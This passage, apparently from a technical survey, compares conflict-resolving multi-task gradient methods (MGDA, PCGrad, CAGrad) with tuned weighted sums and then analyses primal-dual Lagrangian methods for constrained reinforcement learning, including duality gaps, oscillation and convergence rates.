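*Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that accounts for both kinds of error. In each round, the algorithm fits a linear critic for every task, updates the MGDA weights and then updates the policy. The weight update multiplies gradient estimates, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. In the noisy example, the squared length of the estimate of $g_1$ is 49 or 1, which averages 25, while the true value is 16. The algorithm therefore multiplies two independent estimates, whose product is correct on average for the given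 critic.

They prove results for two versions. The first uses many samples to set the weights in every round and stays close to MGDA's direction. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples per task to bring the expected squared length of the MGDA step down to $\varepsilon$ plus the critic's approximation error. The second updates the weights only once per round and needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, but its distance from MGDA's direction may never shrink. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as many samples in the first version and 8 times as many in the second. Both versions end at the same kind of point, so the extra samples mostly improve the update directions along the way.

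MoCo's theorems also extend to actor-critic methods, with the critic as an inner problem that the algorithm solves alongside the main one. The theorems require this inner problem to be strongly convex, which is reasonable for a suitable linear critic but not for a neural network, so neither analysis covers the deep critics that practical systems use.

The optimiser can also turn an update that improves every objective into one that does not. Yu and colleagues recommend passing PCGrad's combined gradient to a standard optimiser such as Adam, which divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of its size. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each coordinate, so MGDA's (0.15, 0.77) and PCGrad's (2, 3) both become (1, 1), before scaling by the learning rate. That direction improves objective 1 at a rate of 4 but leaves objective 2 unchanged to first order.

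## Conflict-resolving updates compared with tuned weighted sums

MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad require more computation per step than a weighted sum, and their convergence theorems don't guarantee a better final solution. They could still be worth the extra computation if they reach trade-offs that no weights can reach, or if they save the developer from searching for good weights. Papers introducing such methods usually report gains over a weighted sum, but two studies from 2022 found that the gains disappeared when the weighted sum was tuned with equal care.

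### Equal weights with a stronger baseline

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the simplest weighted sum, in which every weight is 1, with MGDA, PCGrad and several related methods. They used three image datasets and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With the plain sum, they used standard single-task training techniques, such as early stopping and a penalty on large parameters, and they tuned the penalty for each method.

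On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of a face, the plain sum and PCGrad both reached a test accuracy of 90.9%, but PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. MGDA reached 90.2%, and a method that draws random weights at every step reached 91.0%. Random weights ignore gradient conflict, so this result suggests that removing conflict wasn't necessary to reach this accuracy on this dataset.

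Kurin and colleagues trained one network on 10 or 50 Meta-World tasks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from stored experience. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat the plain sum on these tasks. Kurin and colleagues enlarged the store of experience, penalised large policy parameters and divided each task's rewards by their standard deviation. With these changes, the plain sum matched the other methods on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and about nine days with PCGrad, so a developer could try 14 weight vectors in the time one PCGrad run takes. The 50-task experiment reused settings from the 10-task one, so it is weaker evidence of each method's best performance.

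"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" suggests that conflict-resolving methods work partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. MGDA can stop at points where the total loss could still fall, and stopping early often improves performance on new data. On CelebA, without other regularisation, most of these methods delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large parameters did. The plain sum reached a similar peak performance if training stopped earlier. This explanation is more speculative for reinforcement learning, where the agent collects new data as it trains.

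### A sweep of weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights as well. In their main experiments, they trained small models that each translated English into two languages. For each pair of languages they trained 54 models, one for every combination of nine sampling rates, which act as weights, and six learning rates. They tuned the learning rate of MGDA, PCGrad and the other methods on the same grid and gave every model the same batch size and number of steps.

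For French with Chinese and French with German, the results of every specialised method fell on the same front as those of the weighted sums. The methods' weights hardly changed during most runs, so each method was in effect a fixed weighted sum. French with Romanian was different because the Romanian dataset was small and the models overfitted it. Weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages, while the specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did worse.

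MGDA also cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved both translation losses, so the extra computation was better used on a larger model.

The two studies differ on equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave a weight below 0.2 to labelling the image, whose loss was about ten times larger than the loss for estimating depth. Their sweep also gave the weighted sum many more chances to produce a good model than a method with six learning rates and no weights to vary. The sweep shows that a weighted sum can match the specialised methods, but not that a developer who can do only a few runs will find the right weights. Xin and colleagues call their grid search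 "computationally prohibitive" and leave reinforcement learning as an open question.

### Trade-offs that no weights reach

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) reply that weighted sums can miss part of the front even in very small networks. They study linear networks with $k$ prediction tasks, a shared layer of $q$ units and a separate output for each task. If $q\ge k$, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, so the front is a single point. If $q<k$, the tasks compete for the shared units.

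With one shared unit, the network's shared feature is a vector $s$ of length 1 with an entry for each training example. Let $\hat y_i$ be the best linear prediction for task $i$ alone. The network's score on that task is $(\hat y_i\cdot s)^2$, where higher is better. Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front if flipping the signs of some $\hat y_i$ can make every pairwise inner product non-negative. This condition is also necessary under two technical assumptions about the front. The signs don't affect the scores because each output can multiply the feature by a negative number. With $q=k-1$ shared units for $k$ tasks, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products.

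With three tasks, the condition fails if an odd number of pairs have negative inner products and none is zero, because each flip changes two signs and so keeps the number of negative pairs odd. Suppose each $\hat y_i$ has length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.3. One choice of $s$ scores (0.65, 0.65, 0), and others give the same scores in a different order. Another choice scores about (0.35, 0.35, 0.35) and is Pareto optimal. But for any weights that sum to 1, the three unequal solutions have an average weighted score of 0.43, so at least one of them beats the balanced solution, and no weights can select the balanced one.

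Hu and colleagues saw this pattern when they used a model with one shared unit to predict three torques in SARCOS, a robotics dataset. They tried 100,000 random weight vectors, and the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front. MGDA and a faster variant each reached a balanced solution in the middle. This is an advantage over every fixed weighted sum, although the user cannot choose which balanced solution MGDA reaches.

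The proof covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and only the cases $q=1$ and $q=k-1$. Hu and colleagues note that a sufficiently wide non-linear network can also fit all tasks at once, which removes the competition for capacity. Extra width does not remove a conflict between rewards for the same reply, such as helpfulness and safety. However, a language model can sample its replies, and Hu and colleagues propose randomisation as a remedy. In the example, picking one of the three lopsided networks at random gives an expected score of 0.43 on every task, which beats the balanced network. Randomising also removes the gaps in the front, by the convexity theorem. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against weighted sums for small deterministic predictors than for large language models.

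### Hypervolume and the MORL-Prompt experiment

The hypervolume of a set $S$ of objective vectors, measured from a reference point $z$, is

$$H(S)=\mathrm{vol}\,\{q:\ z\le q\le p\ \text{ for some } p\in S\},$$

where the inequalities hold for every objective. With two objectives, each point forms a rectangle with the reference point, and $H$ is the area that the rectangles cover together. Take the front (9, 2), (5, 5), (2, 9) with the reference point (0, 0). The first rectangle has an area of $9\times2=18$. The second adds $5\times(5-2)=15$ and the third adds $2\times(9-5)=8$, for a total of 41.

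*MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network to write five-token prompts for a frozen language model, either GPT-2 or a small version of Flan-T5. The tasks were turning modern English into Shakespearean English and translating German into English. Each task had three rewards, including one for positive sentiment. The paper compared four training signals: the average reward, the product of the rewards, the hypervolume of the outputs from a prompt, and MGDA's common improvement direction.

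| Training signal | Shakespeare: content, style, sentiment | Translation: content, BLEU, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6, 79.3, 38.3 | 32.1, 32.0, 46.4 |
| Product | 34.6, 57.8, 35.1 | 33.0, 31.7, 46.5 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4, 67.9, 38.8 | 31.2, 30.5, 48.7 |
| MGDA | 22.4, 66.5, 38.1 | 31.5, 31.9, 46.0 |

BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation. On the Shakespeare task, averaging the rewards favoured style at the expense of content, while multiplying them gave the best content score. MGDA did poorly. Hypervolume beat it on all three Shakespeare rewards, and the average beat it by less than a point on each of the three translation rewards.

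Jafari and colleagues conclude that the product and hypervolume rewards balance the objectives better than MGDA or the average. But they chose each method's checkpoint by its product of rewards, which favours the method that trains on the product. They also tested only one weighted sum, the equally weighted average. A higher weight on content might have fixed the imbalance, so the experiment doesn't show that a tuned weighted sum would lose. The experiment used three random seeds and models that were already small in 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

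Hypervolume also rewards lucky outputs. Suppose one prompt produces nine replies that score (0.2, 0.2) and one that scores (0.9, 0.9), while another prompt always produces replies that score (0.6, 0.6). The first has a hypervolume of 0.81 and the second 0.36, although most users would prefer the second. Averaging the product of the two scores over replies ranks the prompts correctly, with 0.12 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

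### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced the MTBench benchmark in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*. It runs thousands of simulations in parallel and includes PCGrad, CAGrad and FAMO, a related method that needs less computation. In their Meta-World comparison, they trained each method with PPO on a billion frames per run, with ten seeds. They conclude that the choice between algorithms that learn from fresh data, such as PPO, and those that reuse old data affects performance more than the choice of multi-task method. They also report that gradient conflict mainly affects the critic. If so, changing only the policy's update leaves most of the conflict unresolved.

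Gradient conflict may also be a poor guide to which tasks should be trained together. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that its task-grouping method achieved success rates on Meta-World 21% higher than those of multi-task optimisers. Its groups also beat groups based on gradient similarity by 35%. These results come from the method's developers, and they do not isolate the effect of the update rule because grouping changes which tasks train together.

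Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying assumption directly, in supervised learning, in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* They trained a small transformer both to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate grids from descriptions, and compared seven update rules across three data mixtures and three seeds. The plain sum had an average joint score of 0.814, against 0.820 for PCGrad, 0.818 for CAGrad and 0.694 for MGDA. MGDA generated grids perfectly but answered only 39% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for the plain sum. The generation gradient was much smaller than the question-answering gradient, which fits MGDA's tendency to favour small gradients.

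The amount of conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final joint score (95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08). In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that removing progressively more of the conflict from the updates did not improve the trade-off. The model was small enough to train on a laptop, so large models could behave differently, but after these results, a developer who wants to reduce conflict needs evidence that it will help.

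These studies give little reason to expect a conflict-resolving update to beat a tuned weighted sum in supervised learning, apart from cases like SARCOS. The question is less settled in reinforcement learning, where most of the evidence comes from Meta-World. Its objectives are success at separate tasks, and the policy knows which task it faces and can act differently in each, so a large enough network could do well at all of them. Helpfulness and safety can conflict within a single reply, and results on separate robot tasks provide little evidence about that kind of conflict. *AutoScale* (2025) identifies the remaining practical problem for weighted sums as finding good weights with little compute, and proposes to do so within a single training run.

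### How the scoring can reverse a ranking

Moving the reference point can change which front has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the front from the earlier example, with points (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9), has a hypervolume of 41, while a narrower front with points (7, 6) and (6, 7) has 48. Measured from (−5, −5), the wide front has 156 and the narrow one 143. A more distant reference point favors extreme policies more. Adding 5 to every reward while keeping the reference point at zero has the same effect, which is a problem for reward models because their zero is arbitrary.

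Multiplying a reward by a constant does not change a hypervolume ranking if the reference point is scaled with it, but it can change a ranking by average score. For example, a policy with rewards (6, 4) has a higher average than one with rewards (4, 5.5), but doubling the second reward reverses the order. Changing the weights used for scoring can also reverse a ranking. In the French–Chinese experiment by Xin and colleagues, MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to it when the languages counted equally.

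A worse method can get a higher hypervolume than a better one if it is run with more weight settings. Suppose a method can reach every point on the line $J_1+J_2=10$. With the origin as the reference point, three evenly spaced policies, including the two ends, have a hypervolume of 25, and eleven have 45. A worse method that reaches only $J_1+J_2=9$ has a hypervolume of about 36 with eleven policies, so it would score higher than the better method with only three.

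Random seeds add noise. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two methods' average success rates has a standard error of about 8 points with three seeds each. With 32 seeds per method, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, so a 5-point gain equals two standard errors. Reporting the best run also adds bias. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 3 runs with identical settings is on average 1.7 points above the mean, and the best of 30 is 4.1 points above it.

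Variation across random seeds doesn't include the variation that comes from tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates and shifted the grid slightly each time. The best result varied six to seven times as much between grids as between seeds. This may help explain why published error rates for MGDA on CelebA range from 8.3% to 10.8%.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should get the same budget for tuning its learning rate, regularisation and reward scaling. For a weighted sum, that budget also covers tuning the weights. The budget should count computing time as well as training steps. If PCGrad takes three times as long to run as a weighted sum, the weighted sum should get three runs for each PCGrad run, or a larger model.

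Researchers should decide in advance what they are comparing. If a user has stated preferences, the fair test is how well each method satisfies them. If the aim is a range of trade-offs, researchers should compare the same number of policies from each method and compute hypervolumes with the same reference point and reward scales. Publishing the objective vectors also helps, because readers can then apply their own preferences.

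Separate runs for each objective show how much room there is for improvement. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) includes ten separately trained agents in its comparison on ten Meta-World tasks. Researchers should also choose settings on one set of data or seeds and report results on another. In the CelebA experiments by Xin and colleagues, the plain sum's error was 8.7% on the data used for tuning and 9.2% on the test data. That 0.5-point gap is larger than the 0.3-point difference between the plain sum and MGDA on the test data.

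## Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

A developer may know how safe a model has to be without knowing how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth. A constrained Markov decision process expresses such requirements as a minimum value $b_i$ for each objective $J_i$ other than the main one, $J_1$. The standard gradient method trains on a weighted sum of the objectives and adjusts the weights during training. An objective's weight rises while the policy falls short of the corresponding minimum and falls while the policy exceeds that minimum.

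### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual updates

The *Lagrangian* adds each limit to the main objective at a price:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_1(\theta)+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\theta)-b_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0.$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is the *Lagrange multiplier* of limit $i$. Suppose we fix the policy and choose nonnegative multipliers to minimize $L$. If the policy meets every limit, setting all the multipliers to zero minimizes $L$, which leaves $J_1$. If the policy misses a limit, raising that limit's multiplier without bound pushes $L$ towards minus infinity. The constrained problem is therefore the same as $\max_\theta\min_{\lambda\ge 0} L(\theta,\lambda)$.

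A *primal-dual method* updates the policy and the prices together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\Big(\nabla J_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i\nabla J_i\Big),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i-\eta_\lambda(J_i-b_i)\big\}.$$

When the multipliers are fixed, the policy update is an ordinary weighted-sum update. Updating the multipliers requires only an estimate of how far each objective is from its limit.

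### Why there is no duality gap

If the policy adapts quickly to the current multipliers, the algorithm in effect solves the problem in the opposite order, $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. The inner maximum, $d(\lambda)$, is never below the constrained optimum, because a policy that meets the limits has $L\ge J_1$. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest value of $d$ and the constrained optimum. If there is a gap, no choice of multipliers leads to the constrained optimum.

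Take the three replies A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4), and require an expected safety of at least 4. The best policy gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, for a helpfulness of 6. On the dual side, A is worth $10-4\lambda$, B is worth $6\lambda$ and C is worth 4, so

$$d(\lambda)=\max\{10-4\lambda,\ 6\lambda,\ 4\}.$$

This is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 6, so there is no gap. Now suppose the model must always give the same reply. The best reply that reaches the limit is C, with a helpfulness of 4, but $d$ stays the same because a single reply always attains the maximum. The gap is now 2, and no value of $\lambda$ selects C.

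Randomisation closes the gap in general, for the same reason that it fills dents in the Pareto front. Let $F(b)$ be the highest $J_1$ available to policies with $J_2\ge b$. Since the achievable values form a convex set, $F$ is concave, and a straight line can touch its graph at $b$ without going below it anywhere. Call the slope of that line $-\lambda$. Then every policy satisfies

$$J_1(\pi)\ \le\ F\big(J_2(\pi)\big)\ \le\ F(b)-\lambda\big(J_2(\pi)-b\big),$$

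which rearranges to $L(\pi,\lambda)\le F(b)$. So $d(\lambda)$ is no higher than the constrained optimum, and it cannot be lower. The proof also shows what the multiplier measures, namely how much of the main objective a slightly stricter limit costs. In the example $F(b)=10-b$, so raising the limit from 4 to 5 costs one point of helpfulness.

With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, so it has zero duality gap by ordinary linear-programming duality. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference for the framework. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the same result for continuous states and actions. They assume bounded rewards and *Slater's condition*, which means that some policy satisfies every constraint by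 a positive margin.

Slater's condition rules out limits at the very end of the curve, where the touching line could be vertical and the price infinite. The margin also bounds the multiplier. If a policy $\bar\pi$ beats a single limit by $\zeta$, then

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\bar\pi)}{\zeta},$$

a bound that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, use to keep the multiplier in a fixed range. In the example, B beats the limit by 6 and has a helpfulness of 0, so the bound is 6/6 = 1, which is exact. If the limit were 10, only B would meet it, with no margin, and every multiplier from 1 upwards would be optimal. If it were 11, no policy could meet it and the multiplier would rise for as long as training continued.

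The result can fail when the limit has to hold in the worst of several possible environments. Each policy may have a different worst case, so the returns are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when the environment is known.

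### What a neural network loses

The proof assumes that the policy class contains mixtures, or something close to them. Otherwise there can be a duality gap, as in the earlier model that decides twice, independently and with the same probability, whether to comply. Under the same safety limit of 4, its best policy complies with probability 0.55 each time and has a helpfulness of 5.0. But the Lagrangian is largest at one of the two extremes for every value of the multiplier, so the lowest value of $d$ is still 6, which leaves a gap of about 1. A method that fully optimises the policy for each value of the multiplier alternates between A and B.

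Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for networks that can imitate any policy closely. If the network can match every policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, the best dual value is below the true constrained optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the main reward and the constrained rewards, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ contains the multipliers for slightly stricter limits. If rewards are at most 1, the multiplier is 1, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, then the bound is 2, compared with a largest possible return of 100.

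This theorem concerns only the dual value, which need not equal the helpfulness of any policy the network can produce. In the two-decision model, the dual value is exactly right, but the best policy still falls one point short of it. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that many networks in use don't meet the theorem's condition, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action distribution. Such a network cannot choose each of two very different actions half the time. A language model's softmax over tokens is more flexible. The convergence proof for their algorithm also assumes that reinforcement learning comes within a fixed error of the best policy for every value of the multiplier, and local optima can violate this assumption.

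Their experiment shows both sources of error on a small map with two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging groups of map squares, so that the policy had to act the same way throughout each group, made the gap larger.

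### Why the final policy can violate the limit

A zero duality gap means that the right multiplier exists, but because of the flat-face problem, that multiplier may not determine the right policy. In the three-reply example, A, B and their mixtures all tie at $\lambda=1$, while a slightly lower multiplier selects A and a slightly higher one selects B. Training again with the multiplier fixed at 1 would therefore not recover the 60/40 policy.

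Suppose that the algorithm starts with $\lambda=0$, finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in each round and uses a multiplier step of 0.03. Each round of A falls short of the safety limit by 4, which raises $\lambda$ by 0.12, and each round of B exceeds the limit by 6, which lowers $\lambda$ by 0.18. After nine rounds of A, $\lambda$ is 1.08, and the replies then repeat the cycle B, A, B, A, A. Three rounds in five give A, so the average over a cycle is the optimal 60/40 mixture. But the policy in any one round has a safety of either 0 or 10, so a developer who stops training after a round of A deploys a model with a safety of 0.

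The average satisfies the limit because the multiplier keeps a running account of the shortfalls. Adding up the multiplier updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(b-J_2(\pi_t)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta_\lambda T},$$

if the multiplier starts at zero. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In the example it is at most 0.036 after 1,000 rounds.

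Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding up violations. *Soft violation* lets a surplus in one round cancel a shortfall in another, while *hard violation* counts only the shortfalls. Over 1,000 rounds of the example, the soft violation is at most 36 and the hard violation is about 2,400. A theorem about soft violation therefore gives little assurance of safety for a system that can do damage while it trains.

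Smaller policy updates do not stop the oscillation. If the model chooses only between A and B, and the policy and multiplier both take very small gradient steps, they circle the solution without approaching it because each pushes the other past its target. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that takes place over time, in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and tries to spend as much of the rest as possible in another place. With the correct multipliers, the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so all policies score equally, including one that stays in a single region.

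One way to apply the existing theory is to save every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the random choice. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 saved policies would take 14 terabytes.

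### Damping the multiplier

The multiplier update is a form of integral control, which sets the control signal in proportion to the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) make this comparison in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They point out that the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, as they do under a badly tuned integral controller, so the penalty is still rising after the violation has started to shrink. Convergence proofs often require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the policy can violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect.

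Their remedy is the *PID controller* common in engineering, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. With a shortfall of $e_t=b-J_2(\pi_t)$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big\{0,\ K_I\sum_{j\le t}e_j+K_P\,e_t+K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big\}.$$

The proportional term responds to the current shortfall and the derivative term to its trend. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping in a simplified continuous-time system. With small gradient steps, this damping is enough for the policy in the choice between A and B to settle at 60% A. It would not help an algorithm that fully re-optimised the policy in each round, because the result would still be A or B unless the multiplier was exactly 1.

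On a robot task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the ordinary multiplier made the cost oscillate throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on the benchmark at the time. PID control adds two settings to tune, and they warn that the derivative term can be unstable. They left a more rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

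*Optimistic* updates use a similar idea, replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ to extrapolate from the last change. For the multiplier alone, this is the same as adding a proportional term with $K_P=K_I$, apart from the cut-off at zero. The policy update also extrapolates, which requires storing the previous gradient and amplifies noise in the gradient estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced one such algorithm, ReLOAD, in 2023. Lu and colleagues list it among the methods whose final policy provably converges, but without a convergence rate.

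### Regularising the policy or the multiplier

Oscillation occurs in the example because the best policy jumps from A to B at a multiplier of 1. An entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ makes the flat face curved, which removes the jump. With $\tau=2$, the policy meets the limit exactly at a multiplier of 0.92, choosing A 51% of the time, B 34% and C 16%. Helpfulness is 5.7 instead of 6. With $\tau=0.5$, helpfulness is 5.98, but the policy is much more sensitive to small errors in the multiplier.

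The developer can also regularise the multiplier. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a quadratic charge on large multipliers, with weight $\omega$. The best multiplier for a given policy is then its shortfall divided by $\omega$, or zero if there is no shortfall. Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves a quadratic penalty:

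$$\max_\theta\ J_1(\theta)-\frac{1}{2\omega}\sum_{i\ge2}\Big(\max\{0,\ b_i-J_i(\theta)\}\Big)^2.$$

A policy can have a positive multiplier only if it misses the limit, so the solution is biased towards violation. In the example, the shortfall equals $\omega$. With $\omega=0.1$, the policy gives A 61% of the time and has a safety of 3.9. In this example the developer could correct the bias by setting the limit to 4.1, but in a larger problem they would not know in advance how large a correction to make.

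### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They train one policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ in the same way as a preference-conditioned policy, with multipliers in place of weights. After deployment the policy stays fixed, but the multipliers continue to update using the rewards the system collects.

Each limit's multiplier now tracks how far the system has fallen behind on that limit. In the three-reply example, the deployed model would keep cycling through three As and two Bs. The long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 if some policy beats the limits, the rewards are bounded, and the reward estimates are unbiased. The average main reward is within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible distance between a single reward and its limit. In the example $B=6$, so a step size of $\eta_\lambda=0.03$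 guarantees an average helpfulness of at least 5.46.

In a test of the method, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. In the simpler three-place problem, an ordinary primal-dual method also met the limits on average while it kept training. But its policy switched behaviours about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier passed the value at which it should have switched, because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The augmented policy has already learned both behaviours, so it switches at once.

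The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so the system may violate a constraint for some time before its average satisfies it. The system must also keep measuring every constrained reward after deployment. This is easy for a robot that can track its position but harder for a chatbot, which would need a reliable safety score for each reply.

### How fast the final policy converges

*Last-iterate* theorems concern the single policy that the algorithm returns, which is the one a developer would deploy. Lu and colleagues prove such theorems for several constraints, using an entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty on the multipliers. They aim for a policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and whose constraint violations are at most about $\varepsilon$.

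Their first design looks slower because it solves the policy problem almost exactly before each multiplier update, but it needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms. The more practical version takes one policy step per multiplier update and needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$. One step is enough because the multiplier moves so little between updates that the previous policy is a good starting point for the next. If training begins with a nearly optimal policy for the initial multiplier, $K$ policy steps per update give a rate of $\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$, which is $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for one step and $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ for two. The algorithm finishes with a few more policy updates at the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy.

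Earlier analyses often assumed that training could start in any state, had rates that depended on possibly unbounded constants, or allowed only one constraint. Lu and colleagues avoid all three limitations, but their main theorems still assume Slater's condition, finitely many states and actions, and exact gradients. The $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ rate also holds for softmax policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, if those features can represent the relevant values with an error of order $\varepsilon^4$. In experiments on small finite problems, their method converged without oscillating and faster than five earlier methods.

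Other recent results count samples instead of exact gradient evaluations, but they don't guarantee that the final policy is good. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) studies finite problems with a simulator that can be queried at any state and action. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) allows general parameterised policies and judges them by long-run average reward.

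| Result | What the guarantee covers | Main assumptions | Cost of error $\varepsilon$ | Cost of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, nearly exact policy updates | the final policy | finite problem, exact gradients | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, good start | the final policy | finite problem, exact gradients | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient evaluations | 11 times |
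| Buckley and colleagues | a random mixture of saved policies | finite problem, simulator | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples | 4 times |
| Xu and colleagues | the average over training | parameterised policy, known mixing time | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps | 4 times |

The mixing time measures how long the starting state noticeably affects later states. When it is unknown, Xu and colleagues can still come close to the same $T^{-0.5}$ rate, but only for very long runs. With a mixing time of 10 steps, guaranteeing a rate of $T^{-0.4}$ requires on the order of $10^{20}$ steps. The best earlier rate for this setting was $T^{-0.2}$, at which halving the error takes 32 times as many steps.

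Buckley and colleagues also give a sample bound for the case where no violations are allowed. With $m$ constraints and a Slater margin of $\zeta$, this bound is about $m^2/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times the bound that allows violations of size $\varepsilon$. For two constraints, $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, that factor is 400. Even in the stricter case, the constraints hold for the mixture of policies, and individual policies in it may still violate them.

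Exploration adds violations. Zhou and colleagues study systems with continuous states whose dynamics have an unknown low-dimensional structure, and they distinguish the policy the algorithm returns from the more exploratory one it runs. Over $K$ episodes, the total hard violation grows as $K^{1/2}$ for the returned policies but as $K^{7/8}$ for the exploratory ones. Halving the average violation per episode therefore takes 4 times as many episodes in the first case and 256 times as many in the second. They stress that neither bound guarantees that every training episode is safe.

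### Deploying a deterministic policy

Many applications call for a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, because it is easier to check and trace. According to the theory above, however, the best policy under constraints usually randomises. In the three-reply example, requiring a single fixed reply reduces helpfulness from 6 to 4. A developer also cannot train the 60/40 policy and then always choose its most probable reply, because that reply is A.

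Montenegro and colleagues study continuous actions, such as motor commands, where the stochastic policy adds random noise to either the actions or the parameters of a deterministic policy. Their algorithm, C-PG, trains with the noise and switches it off for deployment. They prove that it converges to the best deterministic policy with any number of constraints, and that this convergence does not depend on the number of states or actions.

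The proof assumes *gradient domination*, which roughly means that a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal. This assumption rules out the bad local optima that make neural policies hard to analyse, but it is difficult to verify for a particular network. For comparison, Montenegro and colleagues cite a sample bound of order $\varepsilon^{-18}$ for D-PGPD, a method by Rozada and colleagues that learns a deterministic policy directly under one constraint. At that rate, halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many samples.

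### Choosing between a limit and a fixed penalty

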